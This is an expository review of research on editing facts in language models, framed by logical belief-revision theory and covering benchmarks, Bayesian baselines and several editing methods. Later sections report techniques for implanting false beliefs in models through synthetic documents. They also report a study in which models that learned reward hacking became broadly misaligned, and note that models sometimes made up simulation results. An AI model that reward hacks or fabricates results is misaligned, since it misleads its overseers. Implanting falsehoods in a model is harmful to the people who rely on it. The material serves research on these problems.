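Before marking an edited model wrong, somebody must decide which facts the edit should have changed. This is easy for Messi's league, harder for his country of residence, and perhaps impossible for Prince's mother. Logicians have studied the general question since the 1970s as belief revision. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue that people who edit language models now face the same problems, many of them unsolved. They also built a small artificial world in which a program can calculate the right consequences of an edit exactly, and compared an edited model with those results.

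### Revision and update

AGM theory takes its name from Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. As the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Logic of Belief Revision* explains, the theory has three operations on an agent's set of beliefs, K. Expansion (+) adds a sentence and its consequences and removes nothing. Contraction (÷) removes a sentence and as little else as possible. Revision (∗) adds a sentence p and removes whatever contradicts it, so it amounts to a contraction followed by an expansion:

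K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

For the Messi edit, p is "Messi plays for Inter Miami". The agent's old beliefs imply ¬p ("not p"), because Messi plays for Paris Saint-Germain and a player has only one club. The agent has to give up either the belief that Messi plays for Paris or the one-club rule. AGM theory makes such choices by ranking beliefs by entrenchment, and general laws usually rank above single facts, so the agent gives up the belief about Paris. It also has to give up "Messi plays in Ligue 1" in the same step, because Inter Miami is in a different league and that belief would still imply ¬p.

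One of the theory's rules, called Vacuity, covers news that the agent's beliefs do not rule out. The agent then just adds the news and draws the conclusions. This sounds harmless, but it goes wrong when the news is about a change in the world. Suppose an agent knows that there is either a book or a magazine on a table, but not both. It then receives one of two messages:

| Possibility at the start | "There is a book on the table" | "Somebody has since put a book on the table" |
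|---|---|---|
| Book, no magazine | still possible | book, no magazine |
| Magazine, no book | ruled out | book and magazine |

The agent should handle the first message by revision, which rules out one possibility, and conclude that there is no magazine. It should handle the second by update, which changes each possibility separately. The magazine may then still be there, and the agent no longer knows that the table holds only one of the two. Vacuity cannot produce this second result. Because the agent's beliefs do not rule out a book, an agent following that rule combines "there is a book" with "not both" and concludes that there is no magazine, whichever message arrived.

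Katsuno and Mendelzon (1992), in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it*, argued that the AGM rules need drastic changes before they can describe update. Their examples of update include a database command to raise Joe's salary by 5 per cent and the changes a robot makes by acting.

They also proposed attaching a time to each sentence. Suppose that exactly one of the two, the book or the magazine, is on the table at time 1. Revision adds "there is a book" at time 1, which implies that there was no magazine then. Update adds the same sentence at time 2, which implies nothing about the magazine at time 1, or at time 2 unless the agent assumes inertia. Attaching times therefore does not solve the frame problem.

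### Three readings of the Messi edit

The request (Lionel Messi, team, Paris Saint-Germain → Inter Miami) could be an update, a revision or a supposition that nobody believes. The answers differ:

| Question after the edit | He has moved | The model was mistaken | Suppose he played in Miami |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which club does he play for? | Inter Miami | Inter Miami | Inter Miami, within the supposition |
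| Which club did he play for in 2022? | Paris Saint-Germain | unclear | Paris Saint-Germain, unless the supposition reaches back that far |
| Are other facts from the same source now doubtful? | no | perhaps | no |

If the model was mistaken, the edit does not show how far back the mistake goes. The athlete may never have played in Paris, or the model may have been wrong only about the current season.

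The last row of the table matters because a mistaken belief is evidence about its source. In an example from *Logic of Belief Revision*, somebody reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learns that the book is a historical novel. The reader should then give up both beliefs, although nobody has denied either. A footballer's transfer gives no such reason to distrust old sports reports.

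Under the third reading, the edit is counterfactual. The in-context edits in RippleEdits make this explicit by beginning with "Imagine that". A weight edit cannot mark the change as hypothetical, so a model edited to place the Louvre in Rome will also give that location to people planning a real visit.

Yet Hase and colleagues point out that almost all evaluations test counterfactual edits, which turn true answers into false ones, although editing is usually meant to do the opposite. Earlier work had found that inserting a falsehood is easier than correcting a mistaken belief, so the usual scores may overstate how well the methods work.

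### Where the right consequences are unclear

Hase and colleagues list twelve open problems, several of which concern consequences. The first of these is that the right conclusion depends on what else a reasoner believes, which they illustrate with the philosopher Carl Hempel's raven paradox. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that is not black is not a raven", so a green apple seems to support it. If somebody has seen every object in the world except one, every raven so far was black, and the last object is a green apple, then all ravens are certainly black. If billions of objects remain unseen, the same apple is almost worthless as evidence. Two people who disagree about the number of unseen objects can therefore rationally draw different conclusions from the same apple.

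The steel subsidy example in *Logic of Belief Revision* is closer to an edit. Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds these as two separate beliefs. Bob infers the second from the first and his belief that Ms Smith will vote for the subsidy exactly when her party supports it. They then learn that the party will oppose the subsidy. Abe still expects Ms Smith to vote for it, and Bob does not. Asking them beforehand only about the party's position and her vote could not have predicted this difference, because they would have given the same answers.

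Language models may also lack a stable order of entrenchment. The philosopher W. V. Quine described knowledge as a web in which people protect the core, such as scientific laws, and revise the edges first. In *Epistemology of Language Models*, Kim and Thorne (2024) tested whether models do the same, using 1,709 observations that conflict with general facts. FLAN-T5-XXL protected the general fact 83.1 per cent of the time when asked to choose the better explanation of an odd observation, but only 7.1 per cent of the time when asked which of two statements to revise. When told that somebody had observed a kidney outside the abdomen, GPT-4 chose to revise "Kidney is located in the abdomen" and kept the statement that the observation contained no mistake.

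The wording of the second task may explain part of the gap, because a model could protect the general fact only by choosing to revise a negative statement, such as "There is no misidentification or mistake in observation", which is easy to misread. These models are also several generations old. Still, if a model's preferences change this much with the form of the question, an editing method has no fixed ranking to follow.

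The next problem is that an edit can be consistent with many possible worlds. Suppose a reliable source reports that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. They could both be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. In a similar case from Almeida and Casals, John was born in Portugal, Pedro was born in Massaguassú, and the two are compatriots, so Massaguassú seems to be in Portugal. If it then turns out to be in Brazil, any of the three original statements might have to be given up. The philosopher David Lewis proposed choosing the possible world most similar to the actual one, but it is often unclear which world that is.

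This objection is weaker than it looks, because a tester who cannot say which nationality is right can still require the two answers to match. After an edit that makes Obama and Trudeau compatriots, a model that calls Obama American and Trudeau Canadian is wrong in all of these worlds. The same approach would have worked for Prince and his new brother, provided the edit made them full siblings. The tester could accept either mother, as long as the model named the same one for both.

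It does not help when the consequence is only a probability. If biologists establish that a newly discovered animal is a vertebrate, few people will know how likely it is to be venomous, and experts may reasonably disagree. Averaging their answers can make things worse, because the result may be a figure that none of them believes. If half say 10 per cent and half say 70 per cent, the average is 40 per cent.

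Some edits have consequences that nobody can work out. If the moon were made of cheese, it is unclear whether the Apollo missions would have brought back cheese and reported it as rock. Hase and colleagues do not expect anyone to need this edit, but they want models to accept any edit that people trust. The way to test this is with edits that would change many other facts, and no set of correct answers exists for such edits. Moving the Louvre to Rome is a milder case, since it could mean that Italy bought the collection or that Napoleon never brought it to Paris.

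An edit such as "The Space Needle is in London" also comes with no source, evidence or surrounding conversation. A person would want to know who said so, and might refuse to believe it. The AGM rule called Success requires the agent to accept whatever it is told, and editing benchmarks in effect follow it, because they count a rejected edit as a failure. Logicians have also developed rules that let the agent reject a new sentence. In semi-revision, the agent first weighs it against the old ones, and in Makinson's screened revision, from 1997, the agent rejects it if it contradicts a protected core. The appropriate rule depends on whether the edit comes from the model's developer or from a stranger in a chat window, which the triplet does not record.

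Full coherence also takes a lot of computation. Almeida and Casals note that AGM revision is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Like Fodor's critics, Hase and colleagues accept that stopping early can be rational. They complain that, in practice, comparisons of editing methods do not hold computation equal, so a method may score better simply by using more.

Their last worry is that nothing in ordinary training obviously teaches a model to revise its beliefs. The text is fixed, and so are the human ratings that developers use afterwards to encourage truthful answers. Raising the probability of "Cowboy Carter" after "Beyoncé's latest album is" only trains the model a little more on predicting the next word, so it is unclear why the model should rationally revise all its other beliefs about Beyoncé. However, models in one experiment learned during fine-tuning to rely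 more on the sources that better predicted later data, which is some evidence against this worry.

Even the strength of a belief is hard to edit, because a model can express it in two ways. It can assign a probability of 80 per cent to the answer "Cowboy Carter", or it can assign a probability near 100 per cent to the answer "Cowboy Carter, I am 80% sure of it". An edit that raises the probability of "Cowboy Carter" to 95 per cent may leave the written "80%" unchanged.

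### A world with a correct answer

To get a definite answer key, Hase and colleagues made up a world and trained a model on nothing else. They took names and facts from Wikidata and kept ten relations, which they arranged in five pairs. In each pair, the upstream property makes certain downstream properties more likely:

| Upstream | Downstream |
|---|---|
| place of education | occupation |
| place of birth | citizenship |
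| position played | sports team |
| sport | time zone |
| type of thing | country |

They chose the pairs largely by how often the relations occur together, which explains why time zone depends on sport in the fourth row. This dependence holds by definition in the artificial world, though in real life taking up another sport does not move anyone to another time zone.

The corpus consists of bare sentences such as "Arthur Green educated at GT school of architecture". Each fact has ten sentences. At least six give the main answer, and the rest may give another. Further sentences label a statement true or false or combine statements with "and", "or" and "not". For about a fifth of the facts, an upstream property was available, and the corpus generator drew the answers from the matching distribution. The other facts are arbitrary and have to be memorised. The corpus contains 100,000 facts and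 204 million tokens. Hase and colleagues trained a language model with 83 million parameters on it for five passes, and the model memorised more than 90 per cent of the facts.

The ideal reasoner is a Bayesian model, which treats beliefs as probabilities and adjusts them to the evidence by the rules of probability. It works mostly by counting. For a basic fact, it adds one to the count of every possible answer, so that nothing has a probability of zero, and divides by the total. For a downstream fact, it uses

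p(o_d | s, r_d) = Σ p(o_d | r_d, r_u, o_u) · p(o_u | s, r_u)

where s is the subject, r_u and o_u are the upstream relation and its object, r_d and o_d are the downstream ones, and the sum runs over every possible o_u. For Arthur Green's occupation, this means taking each school he might have attended, multiplying the probability that he went there by the share of its students with that occupation, and adding up the results.

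Suppose that there are only three schools, and that the corpus places Green at the GT school of architecture seven times and at Yale three times. The edit changes his school to Yale. In the reported results, an edit counts as just enough extra sentences to bring the new fact to a probability of 95 per cent, which here takes 167. With made-up figures for the occupations, the calculation is:

| School | Probability before | Probability after | Architects among its students | Politicians among its students |
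|---|---|---|---|---|
| GT school of architecture | 8/13 = 0.62 | 8/180 = 0.04 | 80% | 10% |
| Yale | 4/13 = 0.31 | 171/180 = 0.95 | 10% | 60% |
| Harvard | 1/13 = 0.08 | 1/180 = 0.01 | 20% | 50% |

Before the edit, the probability that Green is an architect is 0.8 × 8/13 + 0.1 × 4/13 + 0.2 × 1/13, or 54 per cent, and the probability that he is a politician is 28 per cent. After the edit, these probabilities are 13 and 58 per cent, so the best answer to "What is Green's occupation?" changes from architect to politician. But a model that became certain he was a politician would also be wrong, because the probability is only 58 per cent. RippleEdits and MQuAKE cannot detect this kind of error because they treat every consequence as certain.

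The method also specifies whether the edit is a revision or an update, which a triplet doesn't. It treats the edit as more evidence about the same unchanging world, which makes the edit a revision. The artificial world has no dates, so the test doesn't cover updates.

### What the edited model got wrong

Hase and colleagues generated 5,000 test cases. They edited the model with LoRA at rank one, changing the same matrices as ROME does, and describe the procedure as extremely similar to ROME. The most informative cases are those in which the edit should also change the best answer about a downstream fact:

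| Measure | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the edited fact | 90% | 100% |
| Accuracy on the downstream fact | 97% | 1% |
| Accuracy on the same relation, another subject | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy on another relation, another subject | 98% | 98% |
| Error in the downstream probability | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| Mismatch between completing and judging a sentence | 0.38 | 0.53 |

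One edit changed where Grace Stone Coates had studied. This should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the edited model did not make this change. Across all edits, including those that should have left the downstream answer unchanged, accuracy on downstream answers fell from 93 to 76 per cent.

Accuracy here means agreement with the Bayesian model's best answer, which changes with the edit. A model that kept all its old answers would therefore fall from 97 per cent to nearly zero. The result is consistent with the edit having no useful effect on the downstream fact, and is not evidence that the edit destroyed anything. Facts about other subjects hardly changed. This pattern is close to pure inertia, unlike the mixture of wrong answers and refusals that Cohen and colleagues found in larger models.

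The last row of the table compares the probability that the model completes a sentence with a certain object to the probability that it labels the whole sentence true. These should be equal because both express the same claim. After the edit, the model completed "Grace Stone Coates educated at" with the new university, but it still did not label the statement that she had studied there as true.

The errors on "and", "or" and "not" were between 0.21 and 0.34, and editing changed them by at most 0.01. The model's probabilities were incoherent from the start, apparently because it had memorised sentences with these words without learning what the words mean. (The check on "and" multiplies the probabilities of the two statements, which is right only if they are independent. Hase and colleagues paired statements at random, so this is a reasonable approximation.)

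That incoherence makes the 1 per cent hard to interpret. The model could have reached 97 per cent before the edit by memorising each person's occupation, without learning that occupation depends on education. If it never learned the dependence, no editing method could have made the model apply it. Hase and colleagues say that a larger model might do better. They also tried only one editing method, and a different Bayesian model would have given different target probabilities.

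The standard is also disputable. The formula derives Coates's occupation from her school and what people at each school generally do, and gives no special weight to the sentences that state her own occupation. This is correct in the artificial world, because everyone with the same education has the same odds of each occupation. But a person who had read several times that Coates was a film producer would have little reason to doubt it on learning that she had gone to a different university. In a truth maintenance system, her occupation would be a premise with its own support. An edited model that kept her occupation would fail this test but behave sensibly by ordinary standards.

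So the experiment does not show that current models fail 99 per cent of the time on probable consequences. Its lasting value is its method, which measures how far a belief should move as well as whether it moved.

### The case against editing

In *Emptying the Ocean with a Spoon*, Pinter and Elhadad (2023) argue that nobody should rely on edits to keep a model's facts correct. Training teaches a model to continue text plausibly, so if most people wrote that Los Angeles was the capital of California, the model ought to write it too. A model can also give contradictory answers to the same prompt. They think editing single facts encourages people to trust models as stores of knowledge, which models were never designed to be.

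Their title refers to the problem of scale. Wikidata had more than 107 million items in October 2023, many with several facts attached, and the facts change every day. Choosing which facts to edit introduces a bias. An edit may also damage obscure facts, which nobody is likely to test afterwards. Some questions, such as which government agency faked the moon landing, have no right object to insert, and a model should challenge them instead.

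Editing methods have since become better at handling many edits, but not nearly enough to answer this. *BetaEdit* (2026) reports tests with thousands of successive edits to a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. After edits with several methods, including AlphaEdit, the model recalled none of the edited CounterFact facts, while after edits with BetaEdit it still recalled about 90 per cent. But recall is the easiest part of an edit, and thousands of edits are still far fewer than 107 million.

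Pinter and Elhadad also argue from computational complexity. Keeping beliefs consistent in a truth maintenance system can be NP-hard, so they conclude that edits will at best spread approximately and will probably miss rarely seen facts. The conclusion is plausible, but complexity is a poor argument for it. NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and working out Messi's league takes only two facts and a rule. The result also applies to the alternative they recommend, storing facts outside the model and retrieving them when needed, because when one entry changes, the entries that depend on it still have to be updated.

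Retrieval also lets the model cite its source, and editing an entry does not disturb unrelated ones. Pinter and Elhadad admit that the model may still answer from what it learned in training. In one test on current events, GPT-3 often gave outdated answers even when given the new information.

A later critique, *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025), argues that a successful edit may only create a shortcut from a prompt to an answer, because nothing in current practice ensures that it changes what the model treats as true. In the paper's example, an edit changes the native language of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English but fails on a negated prompt, much like the edit to DiCaprio's citizenship. The gap that Hase and colleagues measured between completing a sentence and judging it true is also consistent with a shortcut.

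Hase and colleagues reply to Pinter and Elhadad that editing is necessary despite its problems, because models in use have to learn new facts and developers need to control particular beliefs, for instance to remove sensitive information. Hase and colleagues treat the open problems as reasons to define the task better. They also concede that if a language model is more like a database than an agent, there is no reason to expect it to keep its contents consistent, and that responsibility falls on the people who built it.

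Pinter and Elhadad have the better case for keeping large numbers of facts up to date, because an outside store is easier to correct and people can inspect it. Their argument is weaker for the few facts that a developer must change inside the model, because scale hardly matters there.

### Revising beliefs within a conversation

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) also compared language models with a Bayesian reasoner, but they supplied the evidence in the prompt instead of editing the weights. Their results are relevant to the worry that models have not learned a way to revise beliefs.

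Filbry and colleagues first checked whether the models' probabilities were coherent. If a model gives one outcome a 60 per cent chance and the only alternative 50 per cent, someone could sell it bets on both for a total of 1.10 and pay out exactly 1 whichever occurs. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. When the researchers asked related forecasting questions in separate conversations, the answers allowed a Dutch book in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule of probability. When they asked the same questions in one conversation, the rate fell to 10 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

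They then had models identify a fictional protein from a series of experiments. The prompt gave the starting probabilities, the chance of each experimental result for each kind of protein, and the results so far. By the end of the experiments, models that answered immediately gave the correct protein a probability at least 30 percentage points lower, on average, than the Bayesian reasoner did. When recent models wrote out their reasoning, they came close to the exact probabilities, and their remaining errors were mostly arithmetic mistakes.

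A harder version had no exact solution and required a simulation. Models that couldn't run one sometimes made up the results. When Filbry and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a Python environment, it wrote a working simulation and matched the Bayesian reasoner.

Recent models can therefore revise their beliefs rationally if the prompt contains the evidence and they have room to reason. This weakens Hase and colleagues' objection as it applies to in-context edits, but much less as it applies to weight edits, because changing a matrix does not make the model go through any such reasoning. The protein task was also easier in one respect, since the prompt contained every dependency. After an edit to Messi's club, a model has to recall that a player's league depends on his club and that where he lives usually does too.

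Coherence in one conversation does not carry over to the next. Filbry and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a lasting shared record of what the model believes. They suggest giving the model an explicit record of its beliefs that persists across conversations and that people can inspect.

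## Training on the consequences: rules, generated text and learned editors

Editing a model's weights to add a fact does not make the model infer the fact's consequences, so several methods derive those consequences at the time of the edit and train the model on them too. The consequences may come from rules mined from a database, text generated by a language model, or a second network trained on earlier edits.

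### Rules mined from Wikidata

Dong and colleagues built ChainEdit, which adds derived edits to the original one. For Messi's move, it would work like this:

1. Mine the rules. For each relation, take 10,000 facts from Wikidata and look for other paths, up to three steps long, between the same two things. Many players are linked to a league both directly and through their club, so "a player's league is his club's league" becomes a candidate. This step produced 3,120 candidates.
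2. Filter them. Put each rule into words and ask a language model whether it is true, usually true, sometimes true, false or uncertain. Keep the rules it calls true or usually true, which left about 180.
3. Find the rules that a change of club triggers, and have the model complete "The league of Inter Miami is".
4. Apply the original edit and the derived edit to Messi's league together, using an existing editing method.

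On the popular edits in RippleEdits, the scores for Llama-3-8B without and with the rules were:

| Method | Logical generalization | Two-step questions | Edited fact recalled | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 18.6 → 58.7% | 34.3 → 37.4% | 99.8 → 90.0% | 38.0 → 41.9% |
| MEMIT-Merge | 19.3 → 61.5% | 33.2 → 39.5% | 98.8 → 98.2% | 40.1 → 39.6% |
| LoRA | 23.7 → 65.7% | 41.7 → 51.0% | 100.0 → 99.9% | 45.6 → 48.2% |

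Logical generalization roughly tripled. Recall fell with MEMIT because the club and the league are both facts about Messi, so both edits use the key for his name but require different values for that key. MEMIT-Merge addresses this conflict. Performance on two-step questions improved much less, since the rules derive particular facts and do not teach the model to combine facts in general.

The gain in logical generalization is also partly due to the choice of test. Dong and colleagues mined rules for the relations in RippleEdits from the same database that supplied the benchmark's facts, so their rules probably resemble the ones used to derive the benchmark's correct answers.

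Damage to other facts was small in some of these results and larger in others. On the version of the questions that kept only connecting facts the model knew, adding the rules to ordinary fine-tuning lowered relation specificity from 69.3 to 47.5 per cent. With 50 simultaneous edits to Qwen2.5-1.5B, adding the rules lowered it from 28.3 to 18.6 per cent for fine-tuning, but only from 36.3 to 35.3 per cent for MEMIT-Merge.

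ChainEdit accepts rules that are "usually true" and then applies them as if they were always true. One of the paper's example rules derives a place's continent from its country, which would put French Guiana in Europe because it belongs to France. Doyle's truth maintenance system could have listed such exceptions on an out-list, but ChainEdit's rules have no equivalent.

A regularity can also be applied in the wrong direction. ChainEdit derives two instructions from the regularity that a person's mother is their father's spouse. If an edit changes someone's father, the new father's spouse becomes their mother. If an edit changes a man's spouse, the new spouse becomes the mother of his children. One RippleEdits edit marries Bill Gates to Ricciarda Cybo Malaspina, and the second instruction would then make her the mother of his three children. This might be right if the edit corrects a mistake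 about whom he married, but it is wrong if he has remarried. The mined rule about spouses' citizenship had the same weakness.

ChainEdit therefore supplies dependency rules, but relies on the language model to judge their direction and exceptions in step 2, where the model considers each rule only in general. Dong and colleagues suggest adding conditions to the rules, and warn that the number of edits could grow exponentially as the rule set expands.

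*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* adds a way to reject an edit. Its method also derives neighbouring facts from rules, then calculates the internal value each one needs. If the value for the main fact does not produce the intended answer, or if too many of the neighbours' values fail, the method leaves the model unchanged. McCain and Turner likewise allowed an action to be impossible, but they tested whether its effects contradicted the constraints. The newer method checks each fact separately, so two contradictory facts could both pass.

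### Implications that the model writes

The deductive closure of a set of statements is everything that follows from it. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, tried to move a model closer to this ideal by having it write its own training text:

1. Start from a statement, called the seed.
2. Prompt the model to write statements that the seed implies and statements that contradict it.
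3. Ask the model how probable each statement is, and find the most probable consistent way of marking them all true or false.
4. Fine-tune the model on the statements marked true.

In step 3, the procedure scores each combination of marks by multiplying their probabilities, and discards any combination in which a true seed has a false implication or a true contradiction. Suppose a model gives "Messi plays for Paris Saint-Germain" a probability of 0.6, the implication "Messi plays in Ligue 1" 0.3, and the contradiction "Messi plays in Major League Soccer" 0.7. If the seed is true, the only consistent combination scores 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.054. If the seed is false, the highest-scoring combination scores 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.196. Because the second score is higher, the procedure rejects the seed, even though the model gave it a probability of 0.6.

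This is how the method corrects a model's existing beliefs. On a fact-checking test, omitting the consistency step lowered accuracy from 83.5 to 77.5 per cent. For an edit, whoever runs the procedure fixes the seed as true, and step 3 only removes text that conflicts with it. The new fact is therefore always accepted, as AGM theory's rule of Success requires.

Akyürek and colleagues tested edits on MQuAKE's multi-step questions with Llama-2-7B, now an old model:

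| Method | 10 edits | 100 edits | 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the edits | 0.7% | 6.7% | 4.1% |
| MEMIT | 11.1% | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| MeLLo | 15.3% | 12.1% | 11.4% |
| Training on implications | 20.0% | 10.7% | 8.1% |
| Training on implications drawn with related facts | 41.7% | 14.2% | 12.3% |
| Training on both kinds | 30.0% | 18.9% | 15.4% |

The scores for ten edits are noisy because there are only three questions per edit. Still, having the model write down related facts before drawing conclusions helped. A model asked only what follows from Messi's move may just rephrase it. If it first writes that Inter Miami plays in Major League Soccer, it can combine the two facts.

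The method also helps with reversed statements, but more with some kinds than others. A model fine-tuned on sentences such as "Jennifer Lawrence's mother is Karen Lawrence" could name the child when given the parent only 2.2 per cent of the time. Training on generated implications raised this to 48.3 per cent, but accuracy in the original direction fell from 95.3 to 87.9 per cent. For sentences that pair a person with a description, the two reversed scores rose only from 3.7 to 10.7 per cent and from 3.0 to 15.7 per cent.

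The model generates the list of effects, including the dependencies and their direction, so nobody has to write rules. Akyürek and colleagues generated only one layer of implications, which is a crude stopping point. That layer includes Messi's league, but not necessarily the clubs he will now play against.

### Thousands of documents about one fact

Synthetic-document fine-tuning goes much further with generated text. It trains a model on thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat the new fact as true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used this procedure:

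1. Write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the fact is true, with background and likely consequences.
2. Have a language model propose types of document, then ideas for each type, then write the documents and revise them once.
3. Put a short tag in front of each document, and mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages.
4. Fine-tune the model with LoRA on the whole collection, which in most experiments was 40,000 documents and 40,000 web pages.

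The description in step 1 can settle, before training begins, questions that a triplet leaves open. For an edit that makes gravity follow an inverse cube law, it can specify whether a year on Earth would have a different length or some other mechanism would preserve it. It could also state that Carminowe's mother adopted Prince, or that Messi moved in 2023 and had played in Paris until then. The direction of change no longer has to be guessed from the edit, provided the writer of the description thinks of the question.

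Slocum and colleagues tested whether a model treats an implanted fact like one it learned in ordinary training. They call this belief depth and measured it in three ways. One of the false facts they implanted is that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

- Generality. The model has to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. None of these tasks states the fact.
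- Robustness. A prompt warns the model that its training included something false and tells it to reason from first principles. In other tests, the model has to find errors in a text that assumes the false fact, or debate a second model that argues against it.
- Internal representation. A simple classifier, trained to tell true statements from false ones by the model's internal activity, judges the implanted statement.

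Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false facts, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B, and compared training on the documents with persuasive prompts and AlphaEdit. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, often implanting one consequence of a fact without the others. It was at a disadvantage because the researchers had to cut each long description into single-sentence edits, a format that suits "The capital of France is Rome" better than the details of a referendum. Prompted models applied the facts well in related tasks but often abandoned them under pressure. Models trained on the documents did well on both counts and sometimes tried to convince their opponent in the debate.

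Longer reasoning made little difference. Qwen3-32B kept the implanted facts when it had up to 1,200 tokens for reasoning, and it switched between accepting and rejecting them partway through in at most about a tenth of cases. Vision-R1 rejected an edited name for a library in Mexico, but that edit appeared only in its prompt.

Training failed mainly on facts that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Training spreads such a fact to some uses without displacing what the model already knew. It worked much better on plausible facts, and the probability a model gave a false fact before training predicted success fairly well. The apparent authority of the people and institutions in the documents had almost no effect, although people normally consider authority,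 as do logicians who let an agent reject an unreliable source.

Implanted facts often remained detectable even when the model's behaviour looked right. In a stricter test on Llama 3.1 8B, Slocum and colleagues trained classifiers to separate implanted false facts from true ones. The classifiers succeeded for most of the false facts, but failed for events after the model's training data ended and for three of the five plausible events before then. The generated documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the classifiers may have picked up traces of that, so their success doesn't prove that the model disbelieved the implanted facts.

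### What makes the documents work

Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how many different instructions were used to generate them. More varied documents hardly affected answers to direct questions but greatly improved performance on related tasks. A model trained on thousands of paraphrases can therefore learn to repeat a fact without using it in other tasks.

The amount of training also matters. A rank-one LoRA adapter implanted facts poorly after one pass through the documents but well after ten. ROME's update is also rank-one, so low rank alone cannot explain why its edits fail to spread, although LoRA usually changes many matrices and ROME changes only one.

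In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) provide indirect support for the idea that related facts help to stabilise each other, using facts that models learned in ordinary training. They took 995 questions that Qwen3-30B had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When the prompt contained misleading opinions or documents, accuracy fell to 33.8 per cent. They scored each fact by multiplying how often the model got it right by the geometric mean of its accuracy on neighbouring facts. Under simulated peer pressure, Qwen2.5-32B lost 16.0 per cent of its accuracy on roughly the third of facts with the highest scores, and 25.7 per cent on those with the lowest. Facts with well-known neighbours may be more stable for other reasons, such as appearing more often in training.

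### Cost and damage

Generating 40,000 documents (about 20 million tokens) for one fact cost roughly $80 with one small commercial model and $16 with a cheaper one. Between 2,000 and 10,000 documents were usually enough for a clear effect, and plausible facts needed fewer than absurd ones.

The training can make a model mention a fact where it isn't relevant. After learning that the drug Relyvrio had done well in trials, a model mentioned it when asked what to consider in choosing a career in health policy. The tag and the web pages in step 3 reduced this problem but did not eliminate it.

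Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found a less visible kind of damage. They asked models whether things were real or fictional, using both real names and invented ones such as the Ondari River. Models trained on documents about a single false fact became worse at telling the two apart, but their scores on three general benchmarks did not change appreciably.

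Their own method largely avoids it, because one round of training serves many facts. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about roughly a thousand facts, with each document preceded by a tag containing its fact. Afterwards, anyone can put a new fact in the tag, and the model often answers as if the fact were part of its own knowledge. In a separate series of training runs, the share of answers that accepted an unseen fact without attributing it to the prompt rose from 9 per cent for the original model to 65 per cent after 100 training facts and 86 per cent after 10,000. The questions were simple, and the unseen facts came from the same generator as the training facts. On some tests of consequences, the method came close to separate training for each fact, but the model abandoned the fact more easily when a user objected.

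Training on documents has a more fundamental limit, which appears when the model is trained further. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its training tasks to earn reward without doing what the designers intended. Learning to reward hack can lead a model to misbehave more broadly. To try to prevent this, Jose and Stastny trained models on documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable, and then taught them to reward hack. The models spoke favourably of reward hacking but still became broadly misaligned. Telling a model during the later training that reward hacking was acceptable did prevent the broader misalignment. *Shallow Beliefs* concludes that documents can predictably add new associations but have unpredictable effects when they have to override existing ones. This unpredictability matters for knowledge editing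 because an edit almost always overrides an existing association.

### A network trained to edit

MEND's second network, which improves on the update from ordinary fine-tuning, learns from paraphrases of the new fact. Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025), in *PropMEND*, replaced the paraphrases with questions about consequences. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient that would make the model more likely to produce the new fact.
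2. Have the second network transform this gradient into an update.
3. Apply the update, and ask the edited model questions that depend on the fact.
4. Adjust the second network to make the right answers more probable, with a penalty for changing answers to unrelated questions.

After training, a new edit requires only steps 1 and 2 and the update itself, so it doesn't need a list of consequences, whereas circuit-based editing needs a chain of facts for each edit.

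Liu and colleagues found that in almost a third of their RippleEdits test questions, the answer appeared word for word in the edited fact, so a model could succeed by repeating it. When they excluded these questions, Llama-3.2-1B's score on questions about consequences was 9.2 per cent before editing, 12.7 with MEMIT, and 22.4 with either PropMEND or the fact in the prompt.

They then wrote short stories about invented people and companies, connecting each one to three real things. In one, Adam Jacobson is born in the United States, works in South Korea and retires to China. The questions ask, for example, for the currency of the country where Jacobson was born. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B, depending on whether the second network had met the real entities (such as the United States) and the relations (such as currency) in its training:

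| Questions | Unedited | MEMIT | PropMEND | Larger PropMEND | Fact in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both familiar | 8.0 | 16.0 | 64.0 | 98.5 | 63.1 |
| New entities | 6.8 | 16.1 | 34.7 | 42.2 | 59.4 |
| New relations | 10.5 | 13.9 | 33.3 | 42.9 | 58.6 |
| Both new | 9.1 | 9.6 | 17.7 | 17.8 | 51.9 |

The larger version had 3.4 billion parameters, more than twice as many as the model it edited, and was trained on 30,000 stories, compared with 4,000 for the smaller one. It made accuracy on the familiar questions nearly perfect, but made no real difference when both the entities and the relations were new.

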